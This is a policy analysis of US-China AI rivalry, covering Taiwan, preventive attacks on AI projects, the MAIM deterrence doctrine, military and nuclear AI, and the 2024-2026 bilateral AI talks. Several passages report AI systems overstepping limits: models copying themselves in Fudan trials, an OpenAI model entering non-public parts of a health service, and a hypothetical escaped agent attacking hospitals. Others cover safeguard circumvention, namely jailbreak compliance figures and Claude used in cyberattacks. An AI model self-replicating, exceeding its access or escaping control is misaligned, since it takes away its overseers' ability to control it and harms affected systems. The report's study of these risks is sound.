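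But the war with Iran is also a warning against expecting a quick victory. Trump promised to win within weeks, and the war was still going on six months later, even though Iran is much weaker than the United States and American forces did not have to land an army on its coast, as China would in Taiwan. The war therefore makes American help for Taiwan look less certain and a Chinese invasion look no easier.

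### Preparation or routine?

In early November 2026 the Chinese navy and coast guard had more than 100 vessels in the western Pacific at one point. A Taiwanese security official said this was a bigger naval deployment than Justice Mission 2025 and that the crews simulated attacks on Taiwanese cities (Lee and Blanchard, 2026, *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in ‘silent intimidation’ of Taiwan, officials say*). China announced no exercise and said the aircraft carrier group in the area was on routine training.

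According to the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, the Institute for the Study of War and the American Enterprise Institute thought China was probably rehearsing the isolation of Taiwan. They pointed to ships from all three of China's coastal commands, and suggested that unannounced drills could shorten the warning before a real attack. In *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't*, written for CSIS, Yang (2026) concluded that several operations had probably overlapped and that the surge was not a single coordinated exercise.

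The timing supports Yang. The carrier *Liaoning* left for the Pacific in mid-October, entered the South China Sea and sailed most of the way around the Philippines before it appeared northeast of Luzon, the main Philippine island, on 4 November. That would be an unusual route for a carrier on its way to rehearse around Taiwan. The air activity doesn't look like a build-up to war either. November's 294 flights were the most in any month of 2026, but 27% fewer than in November 2025. The busiest day was 2 November, with 49 aircraft. Between 14 and 20 November, when leaders met in Shenzhen, the average was four a day.

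Still, crews can learn to isolate Taiwan during operations that nobody planned as a rehearsal, so the surge could be both routine and useful preparation. Before an invasion, China would have to move large numbers of troops to the coast, requisition ferries, call up reservists and stockpile fuel and blood, which would be hard to hide for long. Lee and Blanchard report warships and simulated attacks, but none of these steps.

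A quarantine might begin with almost no warning, because China could start it with coast guard ships already on patrol. Analysts told CNA in July that China was trying to make a wider range of operations routine, including coast guard activity east of Taiwan (CNA's *‘Extraordinary confluence’* (2026)). The more often those ships are there, the less their presence would warn of a quarantine. A drop in activity is also a poor guide to China's intentions. Chinese coast guard activity was slightly lower from May to December 2025 than in the same months of 2024. CSIS's *Tracking China’s Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025* suggests this was probably a temporary change of tactics, perhaps combined with the effects of the purges, rather than a change in China's aims.

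### The political signals of 2026

Xi's public message softened during the year. In May he warned Trump that mishandling Taiwan could lead to conflict. On 12 November he gave a major speech that urged peaceful unification and didn't mention force, though the naval surge had just begun to recede. A week later in Shenzhen, he asked Trump to do the right thing on Taiwan, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). Trump kept to the usual American wording on independence.

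Arms sales have changed more than the wording has. Washington announced packages worth about $11 billion in December 2025, the largest ever for Taiwan, and China held its Justice Mission 2025 exercise less than two weeks later. Trump called the next package, worth $14 billion, a negotiating chip, and he has given no date for it. Connell found that Washington did not notify Congress of any sales to Taiwan in November. A delay may keep relations calm before a summit, but it also gives Beijing a reason to think that pressure works, and Taiwan will get its weapons later.

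The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) won 10 of the 22 top local posts in Taiwan's elections on 28 November, up from five in 2022, although the Kuomintang kept Taipei and New Taipei. China refuses to deal with the DPP, which rejects Beijing's claim to the island, and prefers the Kuomintang, which favours closer ties. China sent no military aircraft near the island on election day. Ha (2026) thinks the result makes a DPP victory in the 2028 national elections more likely (*China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*).

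If Chinese leaders concluded that Taiwanese voters would never choose a friendlier government, they would have less reason to wait for peaceful unification. Local election results would not justify that conclusion, because they depend largely on local issues. The DPP did so badly in the 2022 local elections that its chair resigned, but it won the presidency 14 months later.

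## How the AI competition itself could lead to an attack

The United States and China could also fight over AI itself. A government that expects to become permanently weaker than its rival may attack while it still has a chance of succeeding. Political scientists call this a preventive attack, as distinct from a pre-emptive attack, which is meant to forestall an imminent one.

Both governments would do better to strike a deal, since a war would destroy much of what they were fighting over. But a government that is about to become much stronger has no good way to commit itself to keeping one. An American president could promise never to use superintelligence against China, but nothing would hold the next president to that promise once China could no longer resist. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney suggests a partial remedy in which the AI is trained to refuse to help overthrow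 foreign governments and to block any successor AI without that safeguard, but suspects that Washington would be reluctant to limit itself this way.

### What would have to be true

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, looked at three ways such a war might start and judged it unlikely in absolute terms. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes a later RAND version that names four variables behind the danger. An attacker also needs to know when to act, which makes five conditions:

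- Leaders believe that their rival is about to gain a large and lasting advantage.
- They expect the rival to use it against them.
- They can see the moment coming.
- An attack would stop the rival or delay it badly.
- They can bear the retaliation.

If one condition is weak, the others matter less. As an invented example, suppose a government values its position at 50 points if its rival gains no decisive lead and at 10 if it does. It sees a 30% chance of such a lead and thinks an attack would have a 50% chance of preventing it. The expected benefit of attacking is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 40, or 6 points. An attack makes sense only if the expected harm from retaliation is less than that. If the government's estimates rise to 90% and 80%, the expected benefit is almost 29 points. The same government could therefore dismiss an attack one year and consider it the next.

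Chinese leaders do not seem to expect a sudden and permanent American lead. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* reports that, by most accounts, Chinese experts see the contest as gradual and think applications matter as much as models. A lag of a few months gives them little reason to think otherwise. But they could change their minds, and leaders' beliefs matter here even if they are wrong. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) warns that officials may treat AI as a war-winning weapon in one field while dismissing it in another.

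China has more reason to expect hostile use. American officials have said openly that they want the largest possible lead in chips, and Delaney points out that the United States has sometimes sought to replace governments it thought were challenging its core interests.

It is harder to tell when the moment to attack is approaching. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, which would leave no obvious day on which to attack. But American companies do give some warning. In November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it might soon reach dramatic acceleration, a statement that analysts in Beijing could also read.

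Data centres are large, fixed targets. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Vogt and Kollars (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, expect the biggest new sites to become high-value targets. But destroying a few would not end a national AI programme, because companies keep copies of their models and can move the work elsewhere. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

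The likely retaliation is the strongest reason to doubt that either government would attack openly. Even a cyberattack carries some risk, since the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging one. Covert sabotage is much more plausible, because the victim may not be able to prove who did it and has less reason to start a war.

Burdette and Demelash also find that a country is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This makes sense because a country that already has AGI knows how powerful it is and may have better weapons to use against a rival that is catching up. Before anyone has AGI, an attacker would have to act on an uncertain forecast of its power. So the United States, as the leader in AI, might be more likely than China to attack.

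Some Americans already discuss attacking first. In a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), the former White House official Jacob Stokes urged the US government to study how it could stop China from reaching AGI first. The options included diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and strikes on Chinese data centres, possibly before the system was finished. William Hartung, an arms analyst, called striking data centres over their possible future use "the height of recklessness". Stokes proposed only a study, but a Chinese planner could cite the report as a reason to prepare for a US attack.

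Past nuclear programmes are the best evidence of how governments behave in this position. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, when neither country had nuclear weapons. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test, and decided against it. No government has launched a preventive attack on the arsenal of a country able to reply with nuclear weapons. The comparison with AI is loose because officials in 1964 knew what an atomic bomb could do and roughly where China was building one, while nobody knows what superintelligence could do or when a project is close to it.

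### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some people think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They named the idea after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. A government that saw its rival making a bid for AI dominance would respond in steps:

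1. **Espionage:** it finds out how far the rival's project has advanced.
2. **Threats:** it warns which developments it will not accept.
3. **Covert sabotage:** it secretly disrupts the project, so that work fails or slows down.
4. **Open attack:** it uses undisguised cyberattacks and, in the last resort, destroys data centres.

If each government expects the other to wreck any bid for dominance, neither gains much by making one, and both have a reason to negotiate limits. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because frontier projects need enormous sites that a capable state could disrupt. They want governments to make the arrangement more stable by agreeing on what each step means and letting each other see more of what they are doing.

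Delaney estimated the probability of each step in the argument, using an American lead as the example. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, Delaney gives a 60% chance that China would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together, these estimates imply about a 25% chance that China carries out the sabotage and the United States backs down. They also imply a 17% chance that China carries it out and the United States refuses to back down, which is the outcome most likely to lead to war.

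These are one analyst's guesses. Delaney acknowledges that they depend on one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard. The guesses don't contradict Burdette and Demelash's low estimate, because most sabotage would fall well short of war.

### Would the threat deter anyone?

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney) argues that MAIM lacks most of what made nuclear deterrence reliable. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to this and other criticisms.

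| Issue | Nuclear deterrence | Objection for AI | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red line | A missile launch | Progress is gradual, so no single step clearly justifies an attack | Fully automated AI research is a usable line, and vague threats can deter too |
| Visibility | Governments can see missiles coming | Developers could hide projects or spread them over many sites | Today's largest data centres are too big and hot to hide easily |
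| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | The source of a cyberattack may be unclear | Fear of sabotage can deter even if nobody can trace it |
| Effect | Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Owners can rebuild or move the work | Protecting a project costs time and money, which slows it |

The proposed red line, fully automated AI research, is better than "AGI", which people define differently, but it is still imprecise. At Google DeepMind, people are still involved in most code changes. If their share fell a little every month, Chinese intelligence would struggle to tell when research had become fully automated, and the company might struggle too.

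The speed of automated research also matters. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis, who wrote *Refining MAIM* (2025) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that it might take only days or weeks, too little time for any response. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take months or years. The acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic fits the slower forecast so far, though it does not rule out a sudden jump later.

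Iskander Rehman and two RAND colleagues raised a more basic problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A threat deters a government when defying it would leave that government worse off than complying. Under MAIM, a government would lose its superintelligence project whether it gave in or was sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats would still push a rival towards less dangerous methods and make it spend on protection. That is a good reason to think MAIM could slow a race, but not that it could prevent one. To deter a determined government, the attacker would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project, which would bring back the danger of war.

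Hendrycks and Khoja also complain that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring. They are partly right, because poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments under any doctrine. But under MAIM, leaders are expected to act on that poor intelligence before anyone has attacked them. Mazarr points out that this reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence held because each side could retaliate after absorbing a strike, so neither had to hurry. Under MAIM, a government that waits too long may lose its chance to act. Mazarr and two co-authors feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

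The two camps also give opposite advice about data centres. Mazarr wants to disperse and protect them so that nobody is tempted to strike, and wants both governments to promise formally not to attack each other's AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it down. Supporters of MAIM want the sites to stay vulnerable, because a rival that cannot reach them may panic. Weak security would let spies follow the project, but it would also let them steal the model. A comment defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article accepts this and counts theft as a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the rivals.

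Resilience looks safer while the United States and China are a few months apart in AI, because neither then has much reason to attack during the years it takes to build protected sites. If one country were far ahead, its rival could see the construction as a sign that it would soon lose the chance to attack.

### Defeat, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence risks defeat, a war that may turn nuclear, and AI that escapes everyone's control. At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. They add that the least cautious developer could decide the outcome for everyone, because responsible people will disagree about what is safe and only one has to go ahead.

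They hedge their argument about preventive war. They find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless, and they doubt that cyberattacks could stop a rival's AI work. But they think a government might risk nuclear war to stop a rival whose AI was visibly improving itself, as the United States risked it over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. The Cuban example supports something milder than an attack. President Kennedy had photographs of the missile sites but still chose a naval blockade and a secret bargain over air strikes.

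Scepticism about superintelligence makes a preventive war less likely, but it also leaves governments unprepared for losing control of AI. This puts AI policy advisers in a dilemma, according to Clark, because convincing leaders that powerful AI will change the world may also convince them that it is worth fighting over.

The risk of an attack depends largely on whether leaders think anyone could control superintelligence. A leader who thinks it would obey its owner has a motive to build it first and to stop anyone else from doing so. A leader who thinks nobody could control it also has a motive to stop a rival, but would gain nothing by building it first and could more easily accept a halt on both sides. The case for taking loss of control seriously rests partly on expert opinion. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers gave at least a 50% chance that power-seeking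 AI would emerge by 2043.

### Does the race make a Taiwan war more likely?

Rendall and colleagues say that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. They cite other authors for this but do not explain how it would happen, so the claim needs testing.

China could attack Taiwan to cut off its American rivals' supply of AI chips. Hendrycks and Khoja note that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years, and Taiwan is where China could do it most easily. But existing American data centres would keep running, so this motive is weakest when an American breakthrough seems imminent. An attack would be a poor way to stop a breakthrough expected within six months. It would do more damage in a race lasting many years, but Chinese leaders would then also have more time to catch up peacefully.

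Events in 2026 do not show the link either. Washington tightened its chip controls on 19 November, and Chinese military flights near Taiwan were unusually few that week. This is weak evidence against a link, since both leaders wanted a calm summit and there was no crisis to make worse.

The AI race could plausibly make an existing crisis harder to contain. A war over Taiwan could spread to AI projects because, as Delaney observes, attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish once the two countries were already fighting. The idea that the race would cause a crisis has much less support.

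### AI in both armed forces

The American and Chinese militaries are already adopting AI, so this route to war does not depend on superintelligence. The American military's Maven system combines images and other data to help officers find and choose targets. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported in 2024 that an army unit using Maven in exercises needed about 20 people to do work comparable to that of a targeting team of about 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's larger numbers.

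Chinese officers have similar ambitions. CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) describes a rapid push to build AI into China's military modernisation. CSET researchers also examined thousands of purchasing requests that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024. These requests are good evidence of what the army wants but do not show whether the systems work or how many units have them.

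Faster targeting could make a crisis more dangerous by giving an advantage to whoever shoots first. In the CSIS invasion games, China usually struck first, hitting American bases at the start. If AI helps each side find the other's ships and launchers within minutes, commanders will have more to gain from an early strike and less time to check whether an attack on them is real. The pressure to strike early is well documented in war games, but how much AI adds to it is an inference, since no two major powers have faced each other in a crisis with these systems on both sides.

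Autonomous systems may also calm a crisis. When Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. If a Chinese fighter destroyed an American drone near Taiwan, Washington would likewise have no deaths to avenge. But pilots and captains may take more risks against machines, and a drone that fired by mistake could kill people before anyone could explain the error.

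AI also makes military strength harder to judge. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can count missiles and aircraft but can't measure the quality of software in the same way. A cyberattack might already have disabled part of a country's forces without its leaders knowing. Two governments could therefore go to war, each believing it would win. Disagreement about relative strength is an old explanation for war, but its application to AI is still theoretical.

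Experiments with language models give a little direct evidence about automated advice. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models make decisions for countries in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now very old, and a simulation without human officials cannot show what a president would do with such advice.

### AI near nuclear command

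The AI Frontiers article *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that leaders would never hand a launch decision to a machine, because politicians trust their own judgement too much and the public would object. It gives this as the reason Biden and Xi found it easy to agree in 2024 that humans should keep control of that decision.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure about every nuclear power. They point to the Soviet "dead hand", a system built to launch missiles if a nuclear attack killed the country's leaders, and think automation might appeal to a weaker state that was losing ground. A government that feared an American first strike guided by AI would have the same motive the Soviet Union had. But the precedent shows only that one government accepted some automation under extreme fear, and by most accounts Soviet officers still had to take part in the launch.

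AI could influence a launch decision without making it. Software may help decide whether a signal is a missile, estimate where it will land and recommend a response. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that several American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Sunlight on clouds had caused the error. AI might have recognised this, or it might have made the alarm more convincing.

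Better software could give leaders more time by analysing signals sooner, but they would lose that time if they adopted faster launch plans. The Pentagon has reported that China is moving towards a posture in which it could launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before the incoming warheads land, which would leave leaders only minutes to decide. With so little time, an official might approve whatever the system recommended if it had always been right before, even though a human would still formally have made the decision.

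## Shared dangers, and what the two governments have agreed about them

A false alarm in one country's missile-warning system would endanger both. Some other dangers from AI are also shared, because each country can be harmed by the other's mistakes, however careful it is itself. That gives the two governments a reason to cooperate while they compete.

### Loss of control

Suppose American and Chinese laboratories each have a 10% chance of losing control of a system that could spread over the internet and do catastrophic harm. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 19%. Even if the American laboratories became perfectly safe, the chance would still be 10%. The United States therefore benefits when Chinese developers use good safety methods. But many methods that keep a model under control also make it better at doing what customers want, so sharing them would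 help a competitor.

Chinese officials acknowledge the danger. In an AI safety framework published in September 2024, a national standards committee warned that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said of AI that nobody can press the accelerator with confidence if the brakes don't work.

Chinese scientists have tested for some of these abilities. In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that an open-weight model from Meta had made a working copy of itself in five of ten trials, and one from Alibaba had done so in nine of ten. The researchers had given the models access to the computer and told them to copy themselves, so the result is evidence that the models have this ability but doesn't show that they tend to escape.

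Chinese companies have made promises too. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was one of 16 companies that agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to set limits on acceptable risk and not to develop or deploy models that would exceed them. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic pledge on safety testing. Their published safety work has lagged behind these promises. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for stricter AI safety, gave DeepSeek and Zhipu an F. The highest grade for an American company was a C+. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so they may miss work that Chinese firms show only to regulators.

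### Terrorists and criminals

A terrorist who wants help making a pathogen will use whichever capable model refuses least. If every American company blocked such requests, the terrorist could turn to a Chinese model, and the resulting outbreak could reach both countries. Open-weight models make the problem worse, because users can retrain them to remove the refusals and nobody can take back the copies once they are published.

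In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, used a common method of getting round safeguards and found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the gap shows how little one country's safeguards achieve when another country's model is free to download.

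In September 2026, Xi called for the two countries to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). China's revised safety framework of 2025 also lists help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the risks. Acting on this could hurt Beijing's interests if it meant restricting the publication of Chinese models, which has won Chinese companies users around the world.

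### Cyberattacks that spread

In 2017 North Korean hackers used a tool stolen from the US National Security Agency to release WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom. It spread to about 150 countries, including China, where it hit universities and petrol stations. An AI agent that could find new weaknesses as it spread would be harder to stop, and it could cause similar harm even if nobody had deployed it as a weapon.

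During an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, officials in Beijing might well have mistaken the intrusion for American espionage.

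Cooperation against hacking is difficult because both governments hack. In November 2025 Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using its Claude model against about 30 targets, and said the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Beijing routinely denies such accusations. A year later, according to AsiaOne, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead. The two governments could still warn each other about accidents and pursue criminals without giving up spying, but each would be receiving warnings from a government it has good reason to suspect.

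### Military incidents that look like attacks

Better engineering makes autonomous drones less likely to fire by mistake. If one does, its owner cannot control how the other side interprets the shot, so avoiding a war depends on giving an explanation that the other government believes.

China has said at United Nations talks since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. In a 2022 working paper, Chinese diplomats proposed banning only weapons with all of five features, one of which is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. The ban would therefore not cover a weapon that people could switch off, even if it chose its own targets. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, the United States and China both declined to endorse a non-binding declaration on military AI that 35 other countries supported.

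### What the scientists have agreed

Scientists have been more specific than their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023, bring together leading Western and Chinese researchers, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. The participants proposed in Beijing in March 2024 that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power improperly, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its makers. They met again in Venice that September and in Shanghai in July 2025.

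Other unofficial talks have included companies and former officials. The *Financial Times* reported that people from OpenAI and Anthropic met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held talks on AI and security since 2019, and have compiled a shared glossary because the two sides often used the same word for different things.

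The participants in these meetings cannot bind their governments, but some advise them. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who took part in the scientists' dialogues, chairs a Chinese expert committee on AI governance. Chinese academics usually need official approval to attend, so their presence suggests that Beijing does not mind the discussion. Foreign colleagues, however, cannot easily tell whether a Chinese academic is giving a private opinion or an official one.

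### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first official talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to hold them. Officials from the White House and the State Department met a delegation led by Yang Tao of China's foreign ministry. The two governments issued no joint text and made no commitments. In separate readouts, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

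That year also brought some cooperation at the United Nations, where each country co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI. Neither resolution was binding.

Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and said that both countries should develop military AI prudently. Both governments reported this in almost the same words. Neither had announced any plan to let AI make that decision, so neither gave up anything it was known to want. They could still use AI to detect missiles and recommend a response, and they set up no way to check compliance. But China had now made, on paper, a commitment similar to the one Britain, France and the United States made in 2022.

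### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

The Lima statement had no successor until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House did not list AI among the summit's results, but *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed there to launch new talks on AI safety. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were unsure how useful the new channels would be. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful and said the meeting had helped to move AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for dialogue.

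The preparations also raised suspicion. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration wanted the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. The agenda for the September summit was also due to include intellectual property protection, which is more a concern of American companies than a shared one. A government that thinks its rival asked for talks out of weakness may expect concessions in return for attending.

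Trade officials held the first round in New York on 20 September, when Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), which carries the official Chinese account, mentions AI only in a single sentence at the end. Four days after the meeting, China's commerce ministry called the talks the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That wording allows for the earlier talks in Geneva, which diplomats had led.

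Having trade negotiators handle AI safety has an advantage, since they meet often and report to people close to Trump and Xi. But AI safety could become one more item to exchange for concessions on tariffs, soybeans or chips.

The more formal agreement resulted from Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later. The White House released its text, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

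| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | AI |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | They agreed to establish a communication channel | The same |

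The two texts are so alike that officials must have negotiated them together. The difference in dates probably matters more than the different names for the technology. A meeting in October would have fit the American wording but not the Chinese.

Neither text requires either government to test or restrict any model, or to share any particular information. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chinese officials were warmer about the dialogue, calling it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

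### What happened in Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in control, the Straits Times reported. China's public summary had mentioned neither subject, EconoTimes noted.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. By 17 November, two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the governments had not announced a separate date for it. Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue, so American officials may count the leaders' conversation as the round. But Xinhua did not describe it as a round of the dialogue and did not mention the incident channel. Officials may also have met separately before the month ended.

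Accounts of what Trump and Xi said about AI differ a good deal. The American version below comes from Trump's television interview with NBC, as reported in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and Bessent's with CNBC the next day.

| Subject | Official Chinese account | Trump and Bessent on television |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Xi urged closer communication and coordination on AI risks | Both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" |
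| Human control | Xi said AI should always remain under human control | Both leaders agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions |
| Military operations | Not mentioned | No "major military operation" without a human involved |

China's official account of the meeting does not confirm the military agreement. Xi's remark about human control comes closest, but it concerns AI in general, and the account presents it as his own view. The account uses the words "the two sides agreed" for the action plan on the wider relationship, but not for anything about AI. After the Lima meeting, by contrast, both governments published the sentence on nuclear weapons. As of 28 November, neither government had explained how the new military pledge would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

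Even if China accepts all of Bessent's wording, both armed forces could probably keep the promise without changing their plans. He said at first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then spoke only of "major" actions. An officer who launched a thousand drones and let them choose their own targets would have been involved in the launch. American policy already allows something like this, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not require a person to approve each target. China's definition of the weapons it would ban is narrow enough to allow something similar.

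Trump's "minimum guardrails" are even vaguer. He told NBC, "We didn't get into the definition." The same day, he said he opposed and would not allow strong regulation meant to control and suppress AI.

### How the incident channel would work

The incident channel is the most practical measure the two governments have agreed on, but they have said little about how it would work. The table is based on Bessent's description, as EconoTimes reports it.

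| Step | What officials have said | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Sending | Either government can alert the other about an incident involving its own models | Whether it has a duty to do so |
| Threshold | The incident must be "serious" | What counts as serious |
| Receiving | The channel is direct | Which office answers, and whether someone is always on duty |
| Response | Nothing | Whether the recipient must reply, investigate or delay retaliation |

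If a Chinese company's AI agent escaped from a test and began shutting down computers at American hospitals, the company would first have to notice, and then tell its government. China requires operators of critical infrastructure to report major network incidents within an hour, but an AI developer running a test may not count as such an operator. If an American company's agent did the same to hospitals in China, California's 2025 law would give the company, if it were a large AI developer covered by the law, 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state agency, or 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. If the White House depended on those reports, it could learn of the incident after the Chinese government did.

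Officials would then have to decide whether the event was serious enough and which country it belonged to. The phrase "its own models" clearly covers a model that a company runs on its own servers, but it is much less clear whether it covers a Chinese open-weight model that criminals in Brazil have downloaded and used to attack an American bank. If the event involved a military drone, the alert might instead go through the separate military crisis arrangement that the two countries plan to sign, which ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes. In a real emergency, officials would lose time working out which channel to use.

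Each government also has a reason to keep quiet about incidents. Suppose that admitting one does a government 5 points of harm, through embarrassment and lost secrets, and that having the other side mistake it for an attack would do 20. If the chance of such a mistake is 50% and an alert would prevent it, the alert prevents 10 points of expected harm, so the government sends it. If the chance is 10%, the alert prevents only 2 points, so the government says nothing. The governments would therefore use the channel mainly to report incidents that the other side was likely to notice anyway. They would not report a model's near-escape inside a laboratory, although other laboratories might learn the most from it.

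The government that receives an alert also has to believe it. A government that had deliberately attacked a power grid could call it an accident and ask for patience. Technical evidence, such as records of what the model did, would make the explanation more convincing, but it could also expose how the model works.

A 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow is a better model for the channel than the Cold War "red telephone" to which commentators often compare it. That hotline, set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, was at first a teleprinter link. In the 1971 agreement, the two governments promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. From 1988 they also had centres staffed day and night to exchange notifications in agreed formats. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes,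 Christopher LaRoche argues that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. Without them, one government could misread a technical accident as an attack even if the channel was working.

A working line is also useless if one side does not answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing suspended several military talks in August 2022 and broke off nuclear arms-control talks in July 2024, both times over Taiwan. The governments would need to exempt the AI channel from such protests, and they have not said they will.

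### Habits of contact, or talk without limits?

Supporters of the dialogue see value in regular contact even before it produces rules. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that working-level contact could make stability between the countries more durable than the leaders' friendship alone would. Kyle Chan of Brookings says Chinese experts and officials need a "green light from the top" before they can engage, and the September agreement gives them one. Chow reports a more self-interested argument from former American officials, who say the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Because that argument is public, Chinese officials may say less in the talks.

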